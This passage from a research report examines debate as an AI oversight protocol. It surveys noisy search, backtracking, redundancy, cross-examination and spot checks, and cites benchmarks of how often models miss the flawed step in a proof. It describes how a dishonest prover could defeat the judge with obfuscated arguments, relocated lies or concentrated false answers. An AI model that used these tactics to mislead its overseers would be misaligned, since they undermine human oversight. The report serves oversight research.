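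Luštrek checked 450,000 positions from a chess program and found that a single move usually changed the program's estimate only slightly. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) adds that positions further down are more often clearly won or lost, and a small error in a numerical estimate rarely turns a clear win into a loss. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought the explanations together. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), the 2010 paper found the problem most severe when players have many moves, neighbouring positions are unrelated, and the estimate can take only a few values. The problem occurs even in some parts of chess.

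Debates do badly on two of these three conditions. A debater can say almost anything, and having ten options per turn raises the growth factor at the balance point from 1.24 to about 2. The judge also usually rules only yes or no on the last claim, so a close call counts as much as a clear one.

Whether neighbouring claims are related depends on the argument. Claims that rest on the same data tend to be true or false together, and a judge who understands one will probably understand the next. Reusing subclaims may also help, since *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology* (Nau, 1983) found that a pathological game became normal when neighbouring positions led to some of the same later positions. But an obfuscated argument with a single flaw splits into one true half and one false half at every step, however similar the halves look.

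Pearl had a different explanation for chess, which was that some lines of play end early, after a blunder, in positions that are easy to evaluate. Arguments can end early too, as when a reviewer points to a version number that anyone can look up. An honest debater benefits if they can force the debate to such a point, but a dishonest one will try to avoid it.

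## Can a debate recover from a wrong turn?

Under the rules considered so far, a debater who picks the wrong branch can't go back and choose again, which is why a small error rate does so much damage in a deep debate. But finding a flaw in an argument is like searching for an item in a long list, and a search can still succeed despite a steady rate of wrong answers if the searcher can turn back.

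### Guessing a number when answers can be false

The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed a version of twenty questions in which one answer may be false. One player thinks of a number up to a million, and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, but allowing one lie raises the number needed to 25. Twenty-four are too few because the lie could be in any of the 24 answers or in none, which makes 25 million combinations of number and lie, and 24 answers can come out in only about 17 million ways. Still, 25 is far fewer than the 41 questions it could take to ask everything twice and repeat a question a third time if its two answers disagree.

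*Noisy binary search* removes the limit on the number of lies. Every answer is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, independently of the others. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, gave a simple method for this problem, which treats the search as a walk on a tree. Each node of the tree stands for a range in which the target might lie, and its two children stand for the halves of that range. At each node, the searcher does the following:

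1. Test whether the target really lies in the current range, by comparing it with both ends.
2. If the test fails, assume that an earlier answer was wrong and step back up to the parent.
3. If the test succeeds, compare the target with the midpoint and move down to the half that the answer indicates.

In a debate, "the target lies in this range" corresponds to "the current claim is false". For example, a prover might falsely claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, and split them into four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Suppose the challenger names 1–8 by mistake. Before going further, it counts again, finds that there are four primes up to 8, as the prover said, and returns to the first split to name 9–16. The mistake adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it.

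### Why the walk gets there

If every mistake costs two steps, the average length of the walk is easy to work out. Suppose each step goes the wrong way with probability ε. After m steps, the searcher has made about εm mistakes and is (1 − 2ε)m levels closer to the target. Reaching a target d levels down therefore takes an average of

m = d / (1 − 2ε)

steps. For 64 levels and ε = 10%, that is 80 steps, of which about eight are mistakes. Without backtracking, the same searcher reaches the target about 0.1% of the time.

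| Steps allowed, for 64 levels at ε = 10% | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| 64 (no room for mistakes) | 0.1% |
| 80 | 59% |
| 90 | 94% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

These figures, like the other unsourced calculations here, are illustrations, not published results. Without backtracking, it would take about 2,500 separate debates, each starting from the top, to reach the flaw with 95% probability. Those debates would involve more than 160,000 choices in total.

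The walk is a random walk with a drift towards the target, and a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows how reliable it is:

P(not there after m steps) ≤ exp(−((1 − 2ε)m − d)<sup>2</sup> / 2m), for m ≥ d/(1 − 2ε).

With 160 steps, twice the average, the chance of failure in the 64-level search is below three in a million. In general, the number of steps needed to reach a target error δ grows in proportion to d + log(1/δ). A tree of d halvings has n = 2<sup>d</sup> bottom claims, so the number of steps is of order log(n/δ). The error rate per step doesn't have to shrink as the tree gets deeper, whereas without backtracking it has to stay below about δ/d.

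Feige and colleagues' result also holds if an adversary sets the error rate of every answer, as long as none exceeds a fixed limit below one half. So the challenger only needs to do clearly better than chance, even on the worst split a dishonest prover can find.

A challenger who errs on 40% of steps but can backtrack would need an average of 100 steps to get through 20 levels, compared with tens of thousands of separate debates if it had to start over after each error. At a 50% error rate, it would make no net progress on average. An obfuscated argument leaves the challenger in this position, because it is no better at telling whether the flaw is in the current branch than it was at choosing that branch.

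### What a step costs

The 80-step figure is based on a single 10% error rate for testing the range and choosing a half together. In Feige and colleagues' method, a step can take three comparisons. If each comparison is wrong 10% of the time, a step may go the right way 73% of the time. The average then rises to as many as 140 steps, or 420 comparisons.

Better methods exist, but all of them face a limit from information theory. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries

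I(p) = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits of information, which is about 0.53 at p = 10%. A lower bound given by Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, implies that a 64-level search needs at least about 117 such answers on average to succeed 99% of the time. So the 80 steps can't be single answers.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, come close to this limit without walking up and down. Their method keeps a weight for every place the target could be and adjusts all the weights after each answer. It also works on trees with many branches per node, where each answer points to the neighbour nearest the target. But the searcher must be able to ask about any node at any time, and in a debate most of the tree doesn't exist until the prover writes it.

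In 2007, Karp and Kleinberg studied a harder version of noisy search, in which answers can become almost useless close to the target. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, since doses just above and just below it have nearly the same effect. One of Karp and Kleinberg's two methods uses backtracking, and the number of answers it needs grows at the slowest possible rate. But Gretta and Price estimate that neither method beats simply repeating each question unless the number of items has at least about 100 billion digits. In their experiments, plain repetition also did better than both. A slow growth rate therefore doesn't guarantee that backtracking needs the fewest answers at realistic depths.

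Karp and Kleinberg's problem also accepts any answer close enough to the target. A debate can't always accept a close answer, because the prover wins if the judge checks the step next to the flawed one.

### Conversations over a bad line

In *interactive coding*, backtracking can also protect a whole dialogue. *Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2015) introduces the field with an example of two people playing chess by telephone. One says "B2 to B4" and the other hears "D2 to D4". Their boards now differ, but the game continues for many days until one player announces victory.

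Sending each move in an error-correcting code helps little, because a single move that is still decoded wrongly ruins the rest of the game. Players could also send their complete strategies in advance, with plenty of redundancy, but a chess strategy has to cover more than 10<sup>40</sup> positions. Schulman (1996), in *Coding for interactive communication*, proved that any dialogue can be protected against random noise on the line by making it longer by a constant factor, however long the original was.

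Schulman used a code in which later messages help the receiver correct earlier ones. Another approach, which Gelles calls rewind-if-error, is closer to backtracking. In its simplest form, each player sends a move and a short fingerprint of the game so far. If the fingerprints differ, the player with the longer record deletes its last move, or both do if the records are equally long. Gelles measures progress with a score that rises by at least one in a clean round and falls by at most three in a corrupted one. The players therefore finish the game correctly if noise affects fewer than a quarter of the rounds. Similar rewinding can protect logical formulas from some kinds of faulty gates.

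All of this corrects errors of transmission, where the message received differs from the message sent, but debaters make errors of reasoning. When a challenger names the wrong half, both sides and the judge read the same words, so their fingerprints match and nothing triggers a rewind. The chess players can compare what one said with what the other heard, but a challenger has no correct version of its choice to check against.

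### Why debaters may not change their minds

Irving and colleagues explicitly rule out backtracking. In their vacation example, if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They admit this is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. But their theory concerns debaters who already use their best arguments, and a debate stays short only if it follows a single line of argument.

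An experiment with handwritten digits shows the value of making a dishonest debater commit to an answer. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. In another version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its answer during the game.

| Pixels shown to the judge | Honest side wins, liar committed | Honest side wins, liar free to switch |
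|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 88.9% | 74.4% |

This is evidence against letting debaters change their answer to the original question. It is less relevant to letting a challenger change its mind about where the flaw is, because a challenger who names 1–8 and then 9–16 has maintained throughout that the total of seven is wrong.

Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues move only downwards, so they don't allow backtracking. The original game doesn't use it either.

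### What a right to retract would need

If a protocol let the prover withdraw its answers and start again from the top whenever it was losing, an honest prover could recover from a mistake. But a dishonest prover could also move its lie each time the challenger found it. The table assumes 64 levels and a 1% error rate for whichever side is honest, with an opponent who exploits every mistake and makes no mistakes of its own.

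| Restarts the prover may use | True claims that pass | False claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 77% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% |

With three restarts, the verdict is an even less reliable guide to the truth than with none. Giving the challenger the same right has the opposite effect, and nearly all claims fail. A useful rule has to let debaters retract only when there is evidence of a mistake, not just because they lost.

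In noisy search, the searcher can get evidence of an earlier mistake by comparing the target with the ends of the range. To get similar evidence in a debate, a challenger would need to tell whether the current claim is true, even after misjudging which subclaim was false. This may get easier lower down, where claims are smaller. A reliable judge's ruling that the bottom claim is true shows that the challenger went wrong somewhere, but not at which level.

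The walk also relies on errors being independent. If a challenger would misread a claim the same way a second time, going back to it achieves nothing. Computer programs can avoid this by using randomness. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (Bille, Ettienne and colleagues, 2018) describes how two parties can find the first place where their long strings differ. They compare two-bit fingerprints of longer and longer sections, then use binary search, backtracking when an answer looks inconsistent. Two different sections have matching fingerprints up to a quarter of the time, but each comparison uses new random bits, so these errors are independent. There is no equally simple way to make a language model's second reading of a claim independent of its first.

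Recovery is sometimes possible even when errors are permanent. *Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) studies a search for a treasure hidden in a tree. Each node has a pointer meant to lead towards the treasure, but some pointers are faulty and lead to a random neighbour. Checking a pointer again gives the same answer. A searcher who follows a faulty pointer will usually meet good ones further on that point back. If nodes have up to Δ neighbours and Δ is large, the searcher can find the treasure efficiently when the share of faulty pointers is below roughly 1/√Δ. Above that, the search time can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

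For a claim with 99 subclaims and one claim above it, Δ is 100 and the threshold is around 10%. If an adversary decides in advance where the faulty pointers lead, the threshold for a searcher moving through the tree falls to roughly 1/Δ, or about 1%. A prover that can predict the challenger's mistakes and build its argument around them has some of this adversary's power.

Finally, the protocol has to prevent stalling. In Irving and colleagues' example of a debate over a very long proof, the challenger has to say which step contains the first mistake. It thereby accepts everything before that step, so it can't reject one statement after another. A challenger allowed to backtrack would need some freedom to revise that choice, with a cap on the number of rounds. In the idealised walk with ε = 10%, a cap of 100 rounds for 64 levels would allow 18 steps in the wrong direction, and an honest challenger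 would lose only about one in 200 of the debates it would win without a cap.

Interactive proofs, in which a verifier tests an untrusted prover with random questions, can tolerate limited rewinding. Gelles describes a result by Bishop and Dodis for proofs sent over a noisy line. A cheating prover survives only if the verifier asks one of a few unlucky questions. Each rewind gives the cheater another chance, but with a cap on rewinds the total risk stays small, and the verifier can reduce it further by running several copies of the proof in parallel. In the restart example above, by contrast, a cheating prover already has a 47% chance on its first attempt, so even one more adds a lot of risk.

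Letting only the challenger retract is much safer if the prover makes almost no mistakes, for instance because it is reporting the steps of a program. The challenger then finds only true claims however often it turns back, and the only downside is extra time. Backtracking therefore works best when the prover is reliable, the claims can be tested one at a time, and the challenger makes occasional mistakes but not always in the same place.

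### When programs run the bisection

There is little need to backtrack in disputes about ordinary computations. *Refereed delegation* lets a weak computer outsource a long calculation to two or more powerful ones, assuming at least one is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Feige and others, who already noted that the powerful computers can be seen as competitors. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later developed protocols for delegating arbitrary computations in this way. According to *Refereed Learning*, these protocols are simpler and much more efficient than methods that rely on one untrusted computer.

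*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses a similar game to find the first difference between two long records. Each party condenses its record into a tree of fingerprints, in which every fingerprint is computed from the two below it. The referee starts at the top, where the fingerprints differ, and asks each party for the two fingerprints below. It checks that each pair produces the fingerprint above, and a party that fails the check loses. The referee then moves to the first of the two fingerprints on which the parties disagree and repeats the process.

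This is bisection again, but the referee chooses the branch by testing whether two strings are equal. For an ideal 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that two different records match is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>, so the risk of a wrong turn remains negligible over 64 levels. Bille and colleagues need backtracking because their fingerprints have only two bits.

Such games are useful for blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, because running a long program on the ledger itself is expensive. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes systems in which one party posts a result and others have a limited time to challenge it. In the simplest version, a challenge makes the blockchain repeat the whole computation. More elaborate versions narrow the dispute through questions and answers. Cryptographic proofs are an alternative that takes little work to check,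 but producing one takes several orders of magnitude more work than the original computation.

These systems work because an honest party can run the same program and get exactly the same record. Two honest reviewers who ask whether a study is flawed may write different arguments and still agree on the answer, so the first difference between their records may not be a mistake. A challenger in such a debate has to judge which difference matters, and that judgment reintroduces the per-step error rate.

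## Can redundancy and cross-checks inside one debate cancel errors?

Backtracking repairs a mistake after it happens. Debaters can also build an argument so that a single mistake doesn't change the conclusion, as engineers do with machines made of unreliable parts. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) worked out how to do this for computers.

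### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

Von Neumann considered circuits of logic gates, each of which turns a few yes-or-no inputs into one output. A noisy gate works out the right output and then, with probability g, reverses it. The design alternates computing levels, which carry out the steps of the original calculation, with correcting levels, which take three separately computed copies of each result and output the majority answer. The majority gates fail as often as the others, so they help only if they remove more errors than they add.

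If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3a<sup>2</sup> − 2a<sup>3</sup>. Including the gate's own failures, the output is wrong with probability

m(a) = g + (1 − 2g)(3a<sup>2</sup> − 2a<sup>3</sup>).

With g = 1%, one vote cuts an error rate of 5% to 1.7%, and a second cuts it to 1.1%. After that, the rate stays just above 1% no matter how many votes follow. The table compares this with passing an answer through a chain of single gates, where nothing corrects the errors.

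| Gate failure rate g | Error after 20 single gates | Highest error with majority gates, at any depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 44% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 15% | almost 50% | 31% |
| 20% | almost 50% | approaches 50% |

Voting stops working at g = 1/6, or about 17%. To see why, let θ = 1 − 2a be the lead of right answers over wrong ones. The formula then becomes

θ′ = (1 − 2g)(3θ − θ<sup>3</sup>)/2.

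When the lead is small, θ<sup>3</sup> hardly matters, so each level multiplies the lead by 3(1 − 2g)/2. This factor is above 1 only if g is below 1/6. Otherwise the lead shrinks from level to level until the output is no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann proved that reliable computation is possible for g below 0.73%. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates is 1/6. In a large circuit, some input must pass through many gates to reach the output, and at failure rates of 1/6 or more, no gate preserves it better than a majority vote. Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. The formula in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives limits of 23% for five inputs and 30% for nine. For two inputs,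 the limit is 8.9%, according to *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007).

A debater who makes mistakes on 1% or even 10% of steps would be well within the three-input limit. But the proof assumes that gates fail independently and all at exactly the same known rate. If some gates may fail less often, the best guarantee Hajek and Weller cite covers failure rates only up to 8.4%.

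Other results cover errors that an adversary places. No design could survive an adversary who can reverse the last gate, so these results deal with *short circuits*, where a faulty gate passes on one of its inputs and ignores the rest, much like a reviewer who reads one piece of evidence and skips the others. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* gives a way to protect any tree-shaped circuit against short circuits in just under a tenth of the gates on every path. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, by Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, raises this to a fifth, and the circuit still grows only polynomially.

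### Three lines of evidence

In an argument, a claim that rests on several independent lines of evidence is the counterpart of a majority gate. Suppose the claim that a dam can withstand a severe flood depends on four facts, about rainfall, drainage, the concrete and the foundations. All four must be right. If an engineer misjudges each one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 18.5%.

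Now suppose engineers assess each fact in three ways and go with the majority. For the concrete, they might drill samples, use ultrasound and consult the construction records. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about each fact only 0.7% of the time, and the chance that it is wrong about at least one of the four falls to 2.9%. This takes 12 assessments instead of four.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the three lines share a source of error, for instance if the ultrasound was calibrated using the construction records. The next table illustrates this with assumed figures, holding each line's error rate at 5% and varying how much of that error comes from the shared source.

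| Share of errors from a common source | Chance that at least one fact is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| One-fifth | 5.8% |
| Half | 10.3% |
| All | 18.5% |

When half of the errors are shared, even a hundred lines of evidence per fact would leave the chance at 9.6%.

### Why a debate gains less than a circuit

In the dam example, someone evaluates all 12 lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. The majority vote makes the challenger less likely to dispute a true line by mistake, because if the conclusion is false, at least two of the three lines must be false. But a challenger who does dispute a true line still loses.

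An honest prover benefits even less because, as in the vote among 99 papers, it can lose over one wrong answer that doesn't affect the result. To prevent this, the rules could require the challenger to defeat two of the three lines. The judge would then have to hear at least two branches at every level before ruling against the prover, which means at least 1,024 final rulings in a debate ten levels deep.

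Debates can also copy the correcting levels directly, by debating some of the intermediate claims three times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose that at each level a true claim has a 1% chance of leading to a false one, and vice versa. With 60 levels and a three-way vote at every tenth level, the final verdict is wrong about 4% of the time, but the judge has to make 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 rulings. Taking a single majority vote over about 30 complete debates is equally accurate. Circuits need internal votes because their output depends on every branch, but a debate's verdict depends on only one, so repeating the whole debate takes fewer rulings.

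### Two decompositions that must agree

A prover can also split the same claim in two ways. For example, counting the six primes up to 16 by halves of the range gives four and two. Counting them by their remainder after division by 4 gives two with remainder 1, one with remainder 2 and three with remainder 3. An honest prover who miscounts in one split will usually get a different total in the other, and can correct the mistake before the challenger sees it.

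A liar can make the tables agree by calling 15 prime in both, but then each table contains a falsehood, and the challenger can look for it in either one. In a debate with 64 levels and a 1% error rate, a challenger who gets one attempt in each decomposition catches a false claim 77% of the time, compared with 53% for a single attempt. Running the same debate twice also gives 77% if the errors are independent, but errors are more likely to be independent when the two debates use different questions.

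A second decomposition can also defeat an obfuscated argument if the challenger chooses it. A prover who falsely claims that 299 is prime can hide the factor among ranges of numbers, but the claim would fail a primality test. However, an honest prover may have only one good argument, and a rule that demands two would reject its true claim.

### Is there a threshold for arguments in words?

UK AISI asks whether anyone can prove a result like von Neumann's for natural language, to turn fragile arguments into stable ones. Circuits have two advantages that ordinary arguments often lack.

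**Later evidence can't correct a misreading of the question.** The theorems let a circuit's designer copy every step and feed in each input, without error, at as many places as necessary. An argument can't copy its reading of a vague question this way, and all the later evidence depends on that reading. If the reading is wrong 5% of the time, no amount of later evidence can bring the overall error below about 5%. If three people interpret the question, they may end up answering three different questions, and a majority vote among their answers would then mean little.

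**Unlike gate failures, errors in evidence may be correlated.** UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by presenting many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Human judges' biases are also correlated, both between judges and over time. What counts as independent may differ between experimental data and conceptual arguments, so AISI suggests starting with engineering, mathematics and scientific research. It also asks whether debate itself could settle questions about independence. That might work for concrete questions, such as whether two studies used the same data set, but it would be harder to show that two arguments don't share a hidden assumption.

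The second problem looks more serious than the error rate itself. A system that errs on 5% of steps is well below the limit of 1/6, but that limit doesn't apply if the same misconception affects all three votes.

### Cross-examining copies of a debater

Language models make one kind of cross-check easy, because developers can question a second copy of a model that hasn't seen the debate so far. Barnes and Christiano introduced this as *cross-examination* in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as letting the debaters and the judge question copies of either debater that cannot communicate with one another. Developers can make such a copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context. Cross-examination tests whether the copies are consistent with each other, unlike prover-estimator debate, which rewards consistency between rounds.

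This makes it harder to exploit vague wording, as in the claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". A fresh copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that protects that part. If the copies agree on a meaning, the challenger knows where the flaw is. If they disagree, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The judge still reads only a small part of such a proof, because the copies of a debater can't adapt their answers to one another.

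Contradictions also arise by accident. If each copy of an honest prover misstates a fact 1% of the time, two copies disagree about 2% of the time. Over 64 such questions, the chance of at least one disagreement is 72%, so a rule that punishes any contradiction would usually punish an honest prover. Asking five copies each question and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about one in 100,000 per question.

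That calculation assumes that errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to repeat the same misconception, and the judge will see them agree on a false answer. Cross-examination is therefore much better at exposing a debater who contradicts itself than one who is consistently wrong. OpenAI's debate team also worried about how cross-examination would affect training, because debaters have to coordinate with their own copies while staying unpredictable to their opponents, who may be copies too. The team suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

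### Replacing many choices with one

Cross-examination can also remove the depth of a debate. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol that does this for judges who give the same answer whenever they are asked the same question. As in the debate about logic gates, the prover writes out the result of every step, the challenger names one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions that need human judgment stays constant, as it does in bisection, however long the computation is.

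For a million steps, bisection requires the challenger to make 20 correct choices. If it errs on 1% of choices, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. In the flat protocol it makes only one choice, so the same error rate would mean success 99% of the time. But choosing one step out of a million may be harder than choosing between two halves. If the challenger checks every step once and wrongly objects to an average of one in a million correct steps, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

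The challenger can deal with false alarms by rechecking the steps it suspects before naming one. Because the whole argument is already written out, the challenger can search it in any order, backtrack freely and commit only at the end. The flat format therefore gives the challenger a chance to recover from mistakes, which the recursive format does not.

An honest prover doesn't get this benefit. With an error rate of one in a million per step, it writes out a million steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a hostile challenger needs just one mistake. The prover can recheck its work before submitting it, but rechecking won't remove errors it makes every time.

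The flat protocol also needs an argument short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorems apply only where a person with enough time could have checked the entire transcript. A debate with 20 halvings covers about a million steps, which a computer can easily write out. One with 64 halvings covers 2<sup>64</sup> steps, which would take almost 600 years to write out at a billion steps per second. Recursive debate can still handle such a computation, because the prover describes only the parts that the challenger asks about. But requiring the whole argument in writing helps against obfuscation, because the challenger can search any argument short enough to write out.

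### Spot checks without a challenger

If a few wrong answers cannot change the result, the challenger may not be necessary at all. Chen and colleagues call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when up to a share α of the judge's answers are wrong. Changing one answer can change which questions come later, and their definition allows for this. It counts only the answers that are wrong for the question actually asked, not the knock-on changes. Their simplest protocol for this case has a single prover:

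1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the judge and its answer, and sends a short fingerprint of the record.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the record matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/α entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The judge answers those questions, and the verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

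The fingerprint stops the prover from changing its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. If more than a share α are wrong, the chance that every check misses them is at most

(1 − α)<sup>2/α</sup> ≤ e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 14%.

For α = 10%, that takes 20 questions, whether the record contains a thousand answers or a billion. Raising the number of questions to 29 brings the chance below 5%. The cryptographic proof covers all the steps that don't involve the judge, and it assumes the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. The number of questions in that version grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

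Honest mistakes are easier to accommodate here than in a recursive debate. Suppose α = 10% and the prover gets 1% of its answers wrong. The result is still right, but a verifier that asks 20 questions and rejects the claim at the first mismatch would reject 18% of true claims. If it instead asks 62 questions and allows up to two mismatches, it rejects only about 2% of true claims and still accepts fewer than 5% of records with more than 10% wrong answers. This change to the protocol is an illustration and assumes independent errors.

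Depth still matters through α, because a deeper argument tends to be less robust. In ten levels of three-way majority votes where all 59,049 bottom claims are true, reversing the result takes 1,024 wrong answers, or 1.7% of the total, so about 115 checks are enough. In ten levels of halving, one wrong answer among 1,024 can reverse the result, so only checking all of them is safe. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's impossibility theorem rules out a general way around this.

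Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalize the redundancy they recommend. Asking each question several times protects against random mistakes but not against a liar, who can put all of its false answers on the same question. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses that must all be sound, and three people check each one. A prover can hide one bad clause by falsifying only two of the 3,000 answers. Random spot checks would have to cover most of the record to have a good chance of finding either. Error-correcting codes avoid this problem in digital data by spreading each piece of information across many places, but nobody has found a way to do the same with human judgments.

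## How often do current models miss the flawed step?

The calculations so far used assumed error rates. Two kinds of experiment give an idea of the real rates. In the first, a model looks for the earliest mistake in someone else's reasoning, which resembles the challenger's task. In the second, it carries out a long series of simple steps, which is closer to the task of a prover that reports on a computation.

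### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, all written by language models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. Models are tested on whether their markings match the experts'. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so it can't do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one.

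| Problems | Average steps in a flawed solution | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 8.6 | 53.5 | 82.4 |

Both models are from 2024, and o1-mini reasons at length before it answers. Scores are lower on the longer solutions, but those solutions also address harder problems. If GPT-4o had the same chance of making a mistake on every step, its score would fall from 79% on the shortest solutions to about 68% at 8.9 steps. It actually scored 51%, so the difficulty of the steps seems to matter at least as much as their number.

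Small models do only somewhat better than guessing from a step's position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a method using only position can find the first error in at most 22.5% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters found it in 33%, and one with 24 billion found it in 32%.

Newer tests use full proofs. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones. The model had to identify the first wrong step or say that the proof was correct, and it was right on 72.3% of the olympiad problems and 75.0% of the university-level ones. The researchers then built a system around the same model. The system breaks each step into smaller inferences, picks out the earliest suspicious ones and, where possible, checks them in Lean, a proof-checking language.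 This raised accuracy to 81.4% and 84.5%, respectively. The gain fits the idea behind recursive debate, that smaller claims are easier to check, although some of it may come from Lean.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They had experts label 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, separating fatal errors from easily repaired slips. They also checked whether a model that rejected a flawed proof did so for a sound reason.

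| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The last column comes closest to measuring what a challenger needs, because a challenger who senses that a proof is wrong but misplaces the flaw will pick the wrong subclaim. The best model in the test fails to locate the flaw 44% of the time, partly because Kong and colleagues chose difficult proofs, keeping those on which an automatic checker gave conflicting verdicts. The models also date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

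Training helps too. Kong and colleagues trained a checker from a model with 35 billion parameters. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it valid. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 would accept only 15% of valid proofs if its readings were independent. To keep their checker from rejecting too readily, the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as examples of correct work. On proofs held back from training, the checker scored 82.1 for its verdicts alone, averaged as in ProcessBench, well above GPT-5.5.

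### Carrying out long chains of steps

Models make far fewer mistakes when each step is simple and fully specified. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words one after another and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

Models that answered directly still did badly. Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong totals in the conversation. Models made more new mistakes when the conversation contained more past ones, and increasing model size did not eliminate this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned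 before each answer did not show it.

The researchers also measured how many additions each reasoning model could do in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 additions, Claude one in 1,940 and Gemini one in 540.

In the reasoning traces in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models lost track of the state of a problem on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a mistake. Only the first rate matters for a debate without backtracking. The second also matters if the debate allows backtracking, but it is still far below the 50% limit.

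An honest prover can also go wrong by reasoning correctly from a wrong earlier answer. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found this in long data-analysis sessions. Failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors. Across models, the most common failure of this kind was a turn that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result.

The error rate can also depend on what else the model has to read. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates three parts of a long task: recognizing items seen before, processing the current item and keeping a count. As the task got longer, models made more mistakes in recognizing old items but none in counting. But when the experimenters inserted irrelevant text before each step, the count went wrong in every run. Even when they repeated the rules before each step instead, recognition errors appeared within 25 steps. This is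 a concern for debate, where the opponent writes part of what a debater reads.

### Voting on every step

Voting can make a low error rate much lower. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model got around one move in 1,000 wrong, so without voting it would have practically no chance of finishing.

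So for each move, they kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system then made all the moves without an error. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, and the required lead is v votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

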